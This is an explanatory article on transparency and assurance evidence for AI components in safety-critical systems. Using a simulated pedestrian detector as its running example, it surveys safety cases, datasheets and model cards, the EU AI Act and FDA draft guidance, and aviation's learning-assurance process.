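# Transparency and assurance evidence for AI in safety-critical systems

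## What transparency means when a safety-critical system contains AI

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples are aircraft flight controls, pacemakers, car brakes and the protection system of a nuclear reactor. Software has run parts of such systems for decades, and for most of that time engineers wrote it as explicit rules. Many newer systems also contain an AI component, a part that learned its behaviour from data. Engineers give a learning algorithm a large set of examples, the training data, and the algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit those examples. They then measure the model's performance on the test data, a separate set of examples that was not used in training.

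Safety regulators decide whether such a system may be used, for what purpose and under what conditions, and they can later withdraw it from use. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered Baxter Healthcare to recall a line of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients at a set rate. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly) reports that the agency had traced some of the pumps' safety problems to software defects.

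A regulator cannot build and test every product itself, so it relies heavily on what the manufacturer can show. Assurance is the work of giving other people justified confidence that a system has a stated property, most often that it is acceptably safe. Assurance evidence is the material the manufacturer offers in support, such as test results, analyses, data records, reviews and records of operation. Some laws require the manufacturer to keep a file of this material, called the technical documentation, and show it to the authorities on request. In some industries the manufacturer must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property. The British offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded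 in 1988.

Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that evidence can be judged sufficient only against the specific safety claim it has to support. Ten thousand test images taken on sunny days, for example, may be excellent evidence about how a system performs in sunshine but no evidence about how it performs in fog. It also matters who produced the evidence, how independent they were, what method and tools they used, and who checked the work. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

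### The pedestrian detector

The example used throughout is a car with a forward-facing camera. The only AI component is a neural network trained on labelled pictures of people. It receives each camera image and returns a box around every pedestrian it finds, with a confidence score for each. A brake controller, which engineers wrote as ordinary rules, applies the brakes when a pedestrian is close enough and the score is high enough.

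Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, built this arrangement in a driving simulator and looked for its failures. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built SMIRK, a similar system with an added radar, and published its code and a complete safety case for the AI component. SMIRK also runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car.

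Every such system has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work. SMIRK's covers only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the assurance method the team followed required 34 items, including the safety requirements, the datasets, logs of data generation and model development, the test results and a record of erroneous behaviour.

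The team identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a person, or it might brake hard for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone that the network mistakes for a person. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The team therefore set numerical limits on both kinds of error. For example, the detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

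### Where a learned component breaks the rules of software safety

Standards for safety-critical software differ a good deal between aviation, cars and industrial plant, but Hawkins and colleagues found that they share five principles. These are called the "4+1" principles because four concern what developers must achieve and the fifth, about confidence, applies to all the others. All five are harder to meet when the software learned its behaviour. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) describes this difficulty as a set of gaps that assurance has to close before autonomous AI systems can reach an integrity comparable with that of conventional systems.

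*Requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards.* To do this, they have to name specific failures. Some infusion pumps registered one keystroke as several, turning a rate of 10 mL an hour into 100, and an engineer can write a requirement to prevent that. A pedestrian detector's hazards are just as easy to name, but the failures that cause them are harder to specify because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The SMIRK team added its requirements to recognise pedestrians of any size and appearance only after a formal inspection of the draft specification. Bennaceur and colleagues learned how much size mattered by running their detector in the simulator, where it consistently failed on children and did comparatively well on adults.

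*The intent of a requirement must survive as engineers break it down into detail.* In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the runway, killing two of the 70 people aboard. One sound requirement was that certain braking devices work only on the ground. The detailed version defined "on the ground" as, roughly, 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for one of the devices, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a film of water and met neither condition, so the software followed its specification and kept the devices from working.

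For the detector, engineers keep breaking down requirements past the point where they would normally start writing code. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the rule that a car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. It derives from this that the detector must find pedestrians from 50 metres away, miss them in no more than one frame in five, and place them within 50 cm of their true position. It then derives requirements on the images, which must show roads from a vehicle's viewpoint and crossings of a British type, and must include a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, conditions, distances and partly hidden figures. Intent can be lost at this step because no rule specifies how many pictures of, for example, small children in the rain are "sufficient".

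*The software must satisfy its requirements.* Developers have to demonstrate this, and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a standard warning. The probable cause was a software error that shut down the descent engines too early, and the tests had not stressed the software enough with brief false signals of touchdown. For a learned component the demonstration becomes statistical, because a requirement such as SMIRK's 7% limit applies to a rate, which tests can only estimate from a sample. If the sample is small, the estimate is very uncertain. The fog experiment of Bennaceur and colleagues had five runs for each type of pedestrian, and even five successes out of five would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

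*Developers must find and deal with hazardous behaviour that no requirement mentions.* In 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But a restart erased the record of the fault, so when the backup failed too, the software went back to the broken sensor. A careful reader of that design could have found the flaw. Flaws in a trained network can't be found this way, because its behaviour is spread over many numbers that no person chose. Some of the failures in the braking simulation involved pedestrians crossing from left to right, a weakness nobody had designed in. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. A change of network and thresholds reduced the number of missed children but increased needless braking. Borg and colleagues added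 safeguards around their network, including a second model that rejects images unlike the training data.

*Confidence must match the software's contribution to risk.* This is the "+1". Losing the primary flight computer of a Boeing 777 could mean losing control of the aircraft, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised one, which therefore needs less evidence. Extra rigour is harder to achieve for neural networks. Borg and colleagues confined themselves to testing because it is far more mature for such networks than the alternatives, and Burton and Herd (2023) report significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for camera-based obstacle detection. Designers can still add an independent safeguard, as at Sizewell, but the failures it protects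 against depend on the design. SMIRK brakes only if the radar finds an object on a collision course *and* the network recognises a pedestrian, which helps prevent braking for false detections on an empty road but doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the network misses.

### Data in place of part of the specification

Most of these difficulties arise because a large part of the detector's specification was never written. Requirements engineers describe a sound design with the formula *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*: if the assumptions *D* about the world hold, and the machine behaves according to its specification *S*, then the requirements *R* are met. A reviewer can read *S* for conventional software, but the detector's engineers specified "pedestrian" by supplying pictures of pedestrians. Banks and Ashmore's *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* states that the training data captures the requirements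 that the trained algorithm should satisfy.

The assumptions *D* are hidden in the data in the same way. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that assumptions about the operating context often stay implicit in the choice of a training set, and that specifying training data remains an open problem. Bennaceur and colleagues' first detector was trained on COCO, a general-purpose collection of labelled photographs. Choosing COCO means assuming that its mix of adults, children and weather represents the road, whether or not anyone writes that down.

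The best evidence for this comes from the next stage of that experiment, in which the team corrected the network's behaviour with new training examples rather than a revised specification. They trained the same network further on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians from a simulator. In clear weather, collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to zero, and in moderate fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100%.

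However, data only partly replaces the specification, because the brake controller and its thresholds are still written rules. Changing only these rules, so that the car began to slow at 30% confidence, cut collisions with children from 100% to 8% (2 runs in 25) without retraining. Correcting the data also doesn't work like correcting a written rule. Retraining on just 50 labelled failures improved almost nothing.

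Anyone who wants to know what the detector is supposed to do has to examine its data as well as its documents. Gauerhof and colleagues say the data should be relevant to the task, complete across the operational design domain (ODD), accurately labelled, and balanced so that no group is neglected. Checking this also requires traceability, meaning links from each hazard to a requirement, then to the version of the data and model, and then to the test that checks it. Without these links, a reviewer may find few children in the training set but be unable to tell which safety claim that weakens.

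### Two kinds of transparency

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Assurance transparency is visibility of the human decisions made over a system's life, including why developers chose or later changed a dataset. Machine transparency is visibility of how the AI component works and why it produced a particular output.

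Assurance transparency for the detector would cover the reasons for using COCO, the decision to add children, the limits of the ODD and the log of changes. Some of this can go into datasheets and model cards, which are short standard documents that describe a dataset and a trained model. Recording the reasons lets other people check them. For example, Gauerhof and colleagues explain their figure of 50 metres by saying that the car is travelling at 60 km/h and that comfortable braking on a damp road slows it by about 20 km/h every second. Braking at that rate takes three seconds and covers 25 metres. The other 25 metres may be an unstated margin for reaction time or a mistake. A reviewer can ask which it is, but would have had no reason to ask if the paper had given only the figure.

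Machine transparency would cover the network's structure, its connection to the brakes, and some explanation of why the network gave a particular shape in a particular image a low score. It overlaps with assurance transparency. When developers alter a training set, Porter and colleagues count the reason for the change under assurance transparency and the altered data under machine transparency.

Visible information can still be useless, so Porter and colleagues borrow four tests from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. Information should come in the right amount, and it should be true, relevant and clear. An inspector would get too much information from all 185 GB of SMIRK's labelled images without a summary, and too little from a single accuracy figure. "No collisions with children" is true of certain simulated scenes in clear weather but would be unfounded as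 a statement about streets. For a council considering the car for roads near a school, the relevant figure is the detection rate for children rather than an average over all pedestrians. Clarity is difficult even among specialists. Borg and colleagues found the measures for object detection so unintuitive that their own team needed training in them. Porter and colleagues concede that nobody has yet established how to determine the right amount of information.

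Others define transparency differently. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven documents, including the European Union's AI Act, international standards and guidelines from expert bodies. Nearly all called for transparency, but they differed on what information should be provided, to whom, and at what stage of a system's life, and their wording was often vague. They also differed on when that life ends, since some included retirement and disposal and others stopped at operation. This was a pilot study of a small, mostly European selection, so it cannot show how extensive the disagreement is, but it does show that a manufacturer's promise of "transparency" is not definite on its own.

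### Who needs to know what

Much of the variation comes from the audience. Five groups have a stake in the detector, and each has a different decision to make.

- Engineers have to find and repair failures. They need the data, the model, the test results broken down by condition, and the links between them. An overall score would not have led anyone to the missed children.
- Regulators have to decide whether the car may go on the road, and where. They need the hazards, the ODD, the evidence for each safety claim and the known weaknesses, in a form that they can challenge.
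- Operators, meaning the driver or, for a driverless taxi, the company and its remote staff, have to know when to rely on the system and when to step in. Porter and colleagues imagine a taxi that warns a remote operator that, if the weather goes on degrading its sensor readings, a human must take over or the car will make an emergency stop. Such a message has to arrive in time and be short.
- Accident investigators work backwards from an event. If a fleet of driverless taxis kept failing to give way in certain places, they would need the recorded outputs and also the history of design decisions, including who changed the training data and why.
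- Affected people bear the risk or the decision, whether or not they use the system. For the detector these are passengers and, above all, pedestrians. They need to know that such cars are about, what the cars cannot do, and where to turn if something goes wrong.

Pedestrians are in the weakest position because nobody asks for their consent before a car with a learned detector drives down their street. Porter and colleagues argue that people exposed to such a system should be able to give informed consent, and that where this is not feasible, a trusted and trustworthy regulator may give it for them. To do so, the regulator needs more information about the system than a favourable summary.

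People who accept all of this still disagree about what manufacturers should have to provide. Some want standard records of data and models, and others want a prescribed development process that leaves a record. A third group favors a written argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe. Some researchers think none of that can make up for a model whose reasoning people cannot inspect, and some engineers would rather judge a system by its record in use. Advocates for the people affected ask for disclosure to the public, while others warn that disclosure has drawbacks and needs limits. The disputes are largely about facts: whether companies' records are complete and truthful, whether reviewers can find the weak points in a safety case, and how well test results or explanations predict what a system will do on the road.

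## The case for standard records of data and models

Advocates of standard records want every developer to answer the same questions about its data and its model, so that a regulator or buyer can see which answers are missing and compare products. The idea comes from electronics, where, as Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Datasheets for Datasets*, even the simplest component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset. Small imperfections in a capacitor may be harmless in one circuit and serious in another, and the manufacturer doesn't know which circuit the part will end up in, so the engineer who does know needs the figures. The same is true of datasets, since the people who assembled COCO, for example, had no reason to expect that someone would train a braking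 system on it.

The datasheet proposed by Gebru and colleagues is a list of questions that follows a dataset's life: why it exists, what it contains, how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers. For instance, a developer who calls a sample representative must also describe how this was checked. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read every question before they collect anything, because someone who expects a question about subgroups can still collect data on any that are missing. They oppose filling in the form automatically because creators would no longer have to think through their answers.

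*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar form for trained models. A model card is one or two pages long and covers the model's version and type, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data and measures used to evaluate it, and the results. The paper recommends breaking the results down by group of people, equipment and environment, and by combinations of these, since a detector might perform well on children overall and in darkness overall but fail on children in the dark. It supports this with an example from car safety. Crash tests began to use dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts, a difference that the earlier tests could not have shown.

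Both forms became popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each, and developers who share models on the public platform Hugging Face have adopted model cards. *Data Cards* (2022), a later framework for documenting datasets, adds that a record can contain facts that examining the data would not reveal. For example, the images in a dataset don't show why someone chose that dataset or which images were deleted from it, so even a regulator with full access to the data would need the record.

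### What each field can reveal

A record of the pedestrian detector's training data needs about eight fields. The most detailed official list of questions is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical device manufacturers. Most of it also applies to cars.

Recording the source of the data can reveal that it doesn't match the place where the system will be used. If the data came from a general photograph collection, a reviewer can ask how many of the pictures show a road from the height of a car's camera, as Gauerhof and colleagues required. The FDA has the same concern about data from patients in other countries, whose illnesses and treatment may differ from those of Americans.

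Records of when, where and with what equipment the data was collected help a reviewer spot shortcuts that the model may have learned. The FDA gives two examples: a dataset in which all the diseased patients were scanned on the same machine, and one in which the photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, include a ruler. A model can score well on such data by recognising the scanner or the ruler. The detector would have a similar flaw if its pictures of pedestrians came from a city fleet with one make of camera and its pictures of empty roads came from a rural fleet with another. Test results would not reveal the flaw if the test images came from the same two fleets, so the record may be the reviewer's only evidence of it.

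The next field covers who and what the data represents. For the detector, it would give the number of adults, children and wheelchair users, and the light, weather and distance at which they appear. A low count of children would have been a good reason to test the detector on them specifically, before Bennaceur and colleagues' simulator showed it failing. The counts should also cover combinations, because a dataset can have many children and many night scenes but no children at night. The FDA generally considers a single collection site inadequate, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for validating a device. The same doubt would apply if all the detector's images came from one city.

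Labelling errors in training data teach a network the wrong answers, and those in test data corrupt its score. If annotators overlook a man in dark clothes beside an unlit hedge in a test image, the test counts a network as correct if it misses him and records a false detection if it finds him. A measured error rate of 2% means little if 2% of the labels are wrong. The FDA therefore asks who the annotators were, what instructions they had, how often they disagreed and how the manufacturer settled the disagreements. It recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions. A separate measurement is better still where one exists. In the FDA's worked example, a model looks for a heart condition in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and the manufacturer checks its answers against ultrasound scans of the same patients' hearts.

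Excluding data can make a test too easy. Engineers often clean training data by removing duplicates and damaged files. The FDA accepts this, but it wants test data processed only in ways that match real use. If an engineer deletes blurred or very dark images from the detector's test set as "poor quality", the test omits the scenes in which pedestrians are hardest to see, even though the car's camera will still produce such images. The record should state the rule for exclusion and how many images it removed.

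Training and test data must be kept separate to prevent leakage, where information from one gets into the other. This can easily happen by accident with video. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second clip of a woman crossing a road yields 300 nearly identical images. If a program randomly assigns one image in five to the test set, about 60 images of her end up there, and the network has trained on near-copies of them all, so its test score partly measures memory. A reviewer can detect this without seeing the images from a record that states whether the data was split by image, clip, journey or city. The FDA goes further and recommends that test data come from different sites and that developers have no access to it while they build the model.

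Version numbers link a test result to the dataset and model that produced it. When Bennaceur and colleagues retrained their detector on pictures of children, they created a new dataset and a new network, so the old test results no longer applied to the detector in the car. The FDA wants manufacturers to report any difference between the version they tested and the version they will sell, and to provide assurance that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test data.

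The final field lists known gaps in the data. For the detector, these might include snow, people on crutches and cameras with dirty lenses. Listing them helps to set the ODD, since a developer who reports having no pictures of snow can hardly justify including snow in the stated conditions of use. Every dataset has gaps, so if this field is blank, the developer has either not looked for them or not disclosed them.

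### How an average can hide a bad night

Suppose the makers of a pedestrian detector test it on 10,000 images. They count an image as correct if the network finds every pedestrian in it and reports none that aren't there. If the network gets 9,800 images right, its accuracy is 98%.

| Light | Images | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,600 | 9,500 | 99.0% |
| Night | 400 | 300 | 75.0% |
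| All | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98.0% |

The overall figure is the average of the day and night rates, weighted by the number of images: 0.96 × 99.0% + 0.04 × 75% = 98%. Night images make up only 4% of the test, so the detector would still score 95% if it failed on all of them. Yet they account for half of the 200 errors, and the detector is wrong about 24 times as often at night as by day.

Those weights reflect the mix of images in the test set, which may differ from the mix on the road. If 30% of the images a car met in use were night images, the same detector would get about 92% of all images right. The average can also mislead developers when they choose between versions. A new version that got 50 more daytime images right but 40 more night images wrong would raise the overall score to 98.1% while the night score fell to 65%. The FDA warns of the same effect in medicine, where good results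 in some groups of patients may mask poor results in others, for whom the device could be unsafe.

A useful record would add counts to the percentages in the table, because a percentage based on fewer images is less certain. If the network got 300 of 400 night images right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 71% to 79%. If only 20 of those images showed children and the network got 15 of them right, the score would also be 75%, but the interval would be 51% to 91%. The record should also give the number of separate journeys the images came from, since 400 images from four video clips contain far less information than 400 independent scenes. It should report missed pedestrians and false detections separately, because a count of "correct" images does not distinguish between them.

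Whether 75% matters depends on the intended use. Poor results at night would count heavily against a car meant to be driven at all hours, but not against SMIRK, whose ODD excludes darkness.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as examples AI safety components in critical infrastructure and in products such as those used for robot-assisted surgery. The Commission also publishes the law's current text article by article.

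*Article 10* requires developers to manage their training, validation and test data (validation data here means examples used to tune a model during development). They must consider where the data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, what biases it may have, and what gaps it has and how to close them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measures and represents, such as those behind the choice of COCO. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, so a detector for rural Finland should not rely on pictures of Rome.

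*Article 11* requires technical documentation. The developer must draw it up before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. If other product laws also require a file, as they do for medical devices, one file has to serve for both. *Annex IV* lists the contents, and in one place uses the word "datasheets" for the description of the training data. The list includes:

- the design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
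- where the data came from, how the developer selected it, and how people labelled and cleaned it;
- the test data, the measures of accuracy and the test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- the accuracy for specific groups of people as well as overall;
- the changes made to the system over its life.

If the pedestrian detector's table compared results for adults and children, it would belong under the accuracy for groups. Darkness is a condition rather than a group, so a manufacturer would have to report the detector's results in the dark under the system's "capabilities and limitations", and a careless manufacturer could leave them out.

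*Article 13* covers the instructions for use given to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", criteria similar to the four tests that Porter and colleagues took from Grice. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, what could reduce that accuracy, and the known risks to health and safety. When appropriate, they must also include performance for particular groups and information about the datasets. The Act deals separately with any explanation owed to individuals.

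These provisions specify what the records must contain more than how they must present it. Many include qualifiers such as "where relevant" or "when appropriate", and none defines a representative dataset numerically. Two manufacturers could therefore comply with quite different documents, which weakens the case that the law will make products easy to compare. The authorities would still be entitled to the same kinds of information from both.

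### Later dates and different routes

None of these record-keeping duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and changed how they apply to certain products. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A developer who follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's research service reports in its briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the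 rest.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under Section A, which include medical devices, but apply to products under Section B only through those products' own laws. Section B already covered motor vehicles and civil aviation, and the 2026 regulation added machinery.

| Where the AI safety component is | How the record-keeping duties apply | From |
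|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Directly | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Directly, as part of the assessment of the device | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Machinery | Through new requirements in the EU's Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Only as vehicle and aviation rules take them up | No fixed date |

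So Articles 10, 11 and 13 would not bind the maker of the pedestrian detector directly. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles or aircraft, and car makers will have to comply with those requirements only if the vehicle rules include them.

Machinery makers had faced two overlapping laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary from a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the machine around it. But the Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data and documentation, into the machinery law in time to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for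 the AI Act.

The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection for medical devices and other Section A products. It may then limit the AI Act's requirements to avoid duplication. Smaller companies may provide the technical documentation required by Annex IV on a simplified form, which assessors must accept.

Two other provisions limit how many records will exist. The first lets a manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A diagnostic device launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without an Article 10 record. The second requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information it will provide, but exempts free and open-source components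 other than general-purpose AI models. A developer who builds on a free and open-source image-recognition network therefore can't use this provision to demand a record from the network's author.

### The American draft and its example

The FDA's draft guidance of 7 January 2025 covers the information a manufacturer should send when it asks permission to sell a device containing AI. Besides the data questions, the FDA asks for a description of the model detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one, and for results in every subgroup that matters, with confidence intervals. These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way.

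An appendix contains an example model card, which the FDA based on research into what non-technical readers find easy to use. The card gives the device's version, intended users and purpose, its accuracy, its known biases and failure modes, the groups that are poorly represented in the data, and the arrangements for updates and monitoring. The FDA suggests including such a card in the summary it publishes for each device. It does not require one and says that its example is not a template, so the format can vary between products.

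A second appendix shows how a completed summary might look, using an invented device that screens patients for "Disease X" from their ECGs. Its developers trained the model on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 patients from five health systems. In the test, the device detected 84% of the people who had the disease and correctly cleared 83% of those who did not. The summary also explains these results to general readers using a group of 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. The device would detect the disease in 168 of those 200 and raise a false alarm for 136 of the other 800.

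The example also shows, perhaps unintentionally, how a standard record can help a careful reader find problems. In a table comparing the new device with an older one, the new device finds 87% of cases and the older one 82%. But the 87% comes from data that the developers used while tuning the model. In the separate study the figure was 84%, which cuts the advantage from five percentage points to two. The summary also labels the two training hospitals A and B and the five test hospitals A to E. If the letters refer to the same places, about two fifths of the test patients came from hospitals that had supplied the training data, contrary to the FDA's own advice. These are probably slips in a made-up example, but a reader can find them because the form includes the source of each figure. A reader could not have found them in a summary that gave only "87% sensitivity".

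The draft is not yet final. On 2 October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. By then it had been a draft for almost 21 months.

### Shared terms and measures

International standards could supply some of the uniformity that the EU and the FDA do not provide. ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system, its models and its datasets. It names and defines each item, so that "provenance" means the same thing in different companies' records. This addresses part of the vagueness that Genovesi and colleagues found in official documents.

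The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which began to appear in 2024, deals with data quality for machine learning. Its parts cover terminology, quality measures, requirements for managing quality, a process for achieving it, and governance. The measures are the most useful part for a standard record because they replace adjectives with quantities. Instead of calling a dataset "complete", a developer can report what proportion of its entries have no missing values. The series lets the developer decide what proportion is good enough. As of October 2026, neither ISO/IEC 12792 nor the 5259 series gave a manufacturer the AI Act's presumption of compliance.

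### Whether a description is enough

Critics object that a record describes the data without showing that the data is adequate. A company could fill in every field honestly for a dataset that is useless for its purpose. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) raise this objection for industrial machinery in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* ("homologation" is the official approval of a product). Because a learned component has no full specification, an assessor can't link each requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it, and ticking off a long list of requirements is not enough. They want manufacturers to supply a safety case.

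Gebru and colleagues argued that people who choose data need certain facts to choose well. They did not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains or to show that the data measures what its makers suppose, and they rejected its use as a checklist. Whether a dataset is sufficient depends on its use, as Hawkins and Kelly argued for evidence in general. A supplier usually can't certify sufficiency because only the buyer knows what that use will be.

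Defenders of records can also reply that a description becomes a test once someone sets a limit, such as SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians. If each of the 400 night images in the earlier example showed one pedestrian within the 50-metre range, and all 100 errors were misses, the miss rate at night would be 25%. That would be enough to reject the claim that the detector meets the limit after dark. The record of the FDA's hypothetical study includes its limits. The device had to find at least 75% of cases, and at least half of its alarms had to be correct, even at the lower end of the confidence intervals. It achieved 82.9% and 54.1%.

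This reply works better for rejecting a system than for approving one. A single bad entry can be enough to reject a safety claim, provided that developers fill in the record truthfully, which auditors have to check separately. A full set of good entries doesn't establish the claim, because someone still has to explain why 7% or 75% is the right limit, and the form doesn't include that explanation. Locherer and colleagues are right about this, although the argument they ask for would need the same facts about data and tests as evidence.

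Another weakness of fixed questions is that, however well people answer them, they expose gaps only in the categories that the form's designers thought of. For example, neither the original datasheet nor *Annex IV* has an entry for the direction in which people walk, and Bennaceur and colleagues discovered their detector's left-to-right failures by running the car. Gebru and colleagues expected people to adapt the datasheet's questions to each field of use, and Mitchell and colleagues did not consider their own list complete, but every adaptation makes records harder to compare.

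## The case for a prescribed and traceable development process

A datasheet or model card contains what a developer chose to report, but supporters of a prescribed process want proof of what the developer did. They want industry and regulators to agree on the steps for building an AI component. The manufacturer would then have to show that it carried out each step and that an inspector can trace any result back through the steps. This view is strongest in aviation, where regulators have approved software this way since the 1980s.

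Aviation came to rely on process because testing alone could never give enough confidence. By convention, a failure that could destroy an airliner must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single test rig would take more than 100,000 years to run that many hours. Engineers can estimate how often a hardware part will break from the record of similar parts, but a software fault is a design mistake that stays until somebody finds it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation's software rules deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require developers to work rigorously to find and correct mistakes.

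### How conventional airborne software gains approval

The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It sorts software into levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The developer must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

Much of the work is making and checking links between requirements, code and tests. Engineers break the system's requirements down into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and finally write code to meet them. An inspector must be able to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it may do something nobody asked for, so the developer must justify or remove it.

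The developer also measures code coverage, the share of the program that the tests exercised. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at Level A they must show that each condition inside a decision can change its outcome by itself. For the Airbus rule that defined "on the ground" at Warsaw, Level A tests would have to show this separately for the weight on the left landing gear, the weight on the right landing gear and the speed of the wheels.

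An inspector learns little about a neural network from either check. The pedestrian detector runs a fairly short program that multiplies and adds using the same huge set of learned numbers for every image. The inspector can trace the program to the requirement "detect pedestrians", but nobody can say which of the numbers fulfil the requirement to detect children. Coverage is even less informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. One photograph of an empty road would be enough, whether or not the network can detect pedestrians.

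### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed to keep the principle of DO-178C but apply it to different work. In a paper that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, the agency argued that assurance should shift to the data and the learning. It calls this "learning assurance", and set it out in detail in the second issue of its AI concept paper, in March 2024. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design running down the left side and testing up the right. EASA's W adds a second descent and climb for the data and the training.

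One example is a runway detector, a network that finds the runway in pictures from a camera on a landing aircraft. The developer first defines the detector's operational design domain (ODD) as a set of parameters with ranges. These parameters include distance, light and weather, as well as camera properties such as brightness and blur from vibration. The range of one parameter may depend on another, so the developer might allow haze only at short distances. Specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning then review the list. The ODD can be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft flies. If it excludes heavy snow, for example, the pilots have to land without the detector in those conditions.

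The developer next writes the data requirements. These cover mostly the same topics as the fields of a data record, but they are targets that the data must later meet. One requirement sets how independent the training and test data must be, and EASA expects it to be stricter where a failure would do more harm.

The developer then collects images to match the ODD, labels them according to written rules and prepares them for training. EASA wants every operation to be reproducible and the finished datasets to be traceable through each intermediate version to the original images. If an engineer cropped the images and deleted outliers, an inspector could repeat both operations and see which images the engineer deleted. The developer may fill gaps with simulated images, though test data should ideally be real. At the end of this step, the developer divides the data into separate sets for training,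 tuning and the final test.

Before training begins, the developer records the type of model, the learning algorithm and the performance it must reach. The model is not allowed to keep learning in service. EASA also asks for a "generalisation bound", a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than on the data used to develop it. Under this bound, the gap will be smaller than some tolerance ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. EASA concedes that for large neural networks the bounds from learning theory are often too loose to be useful, unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. A large separate test set can give a tighter bound.

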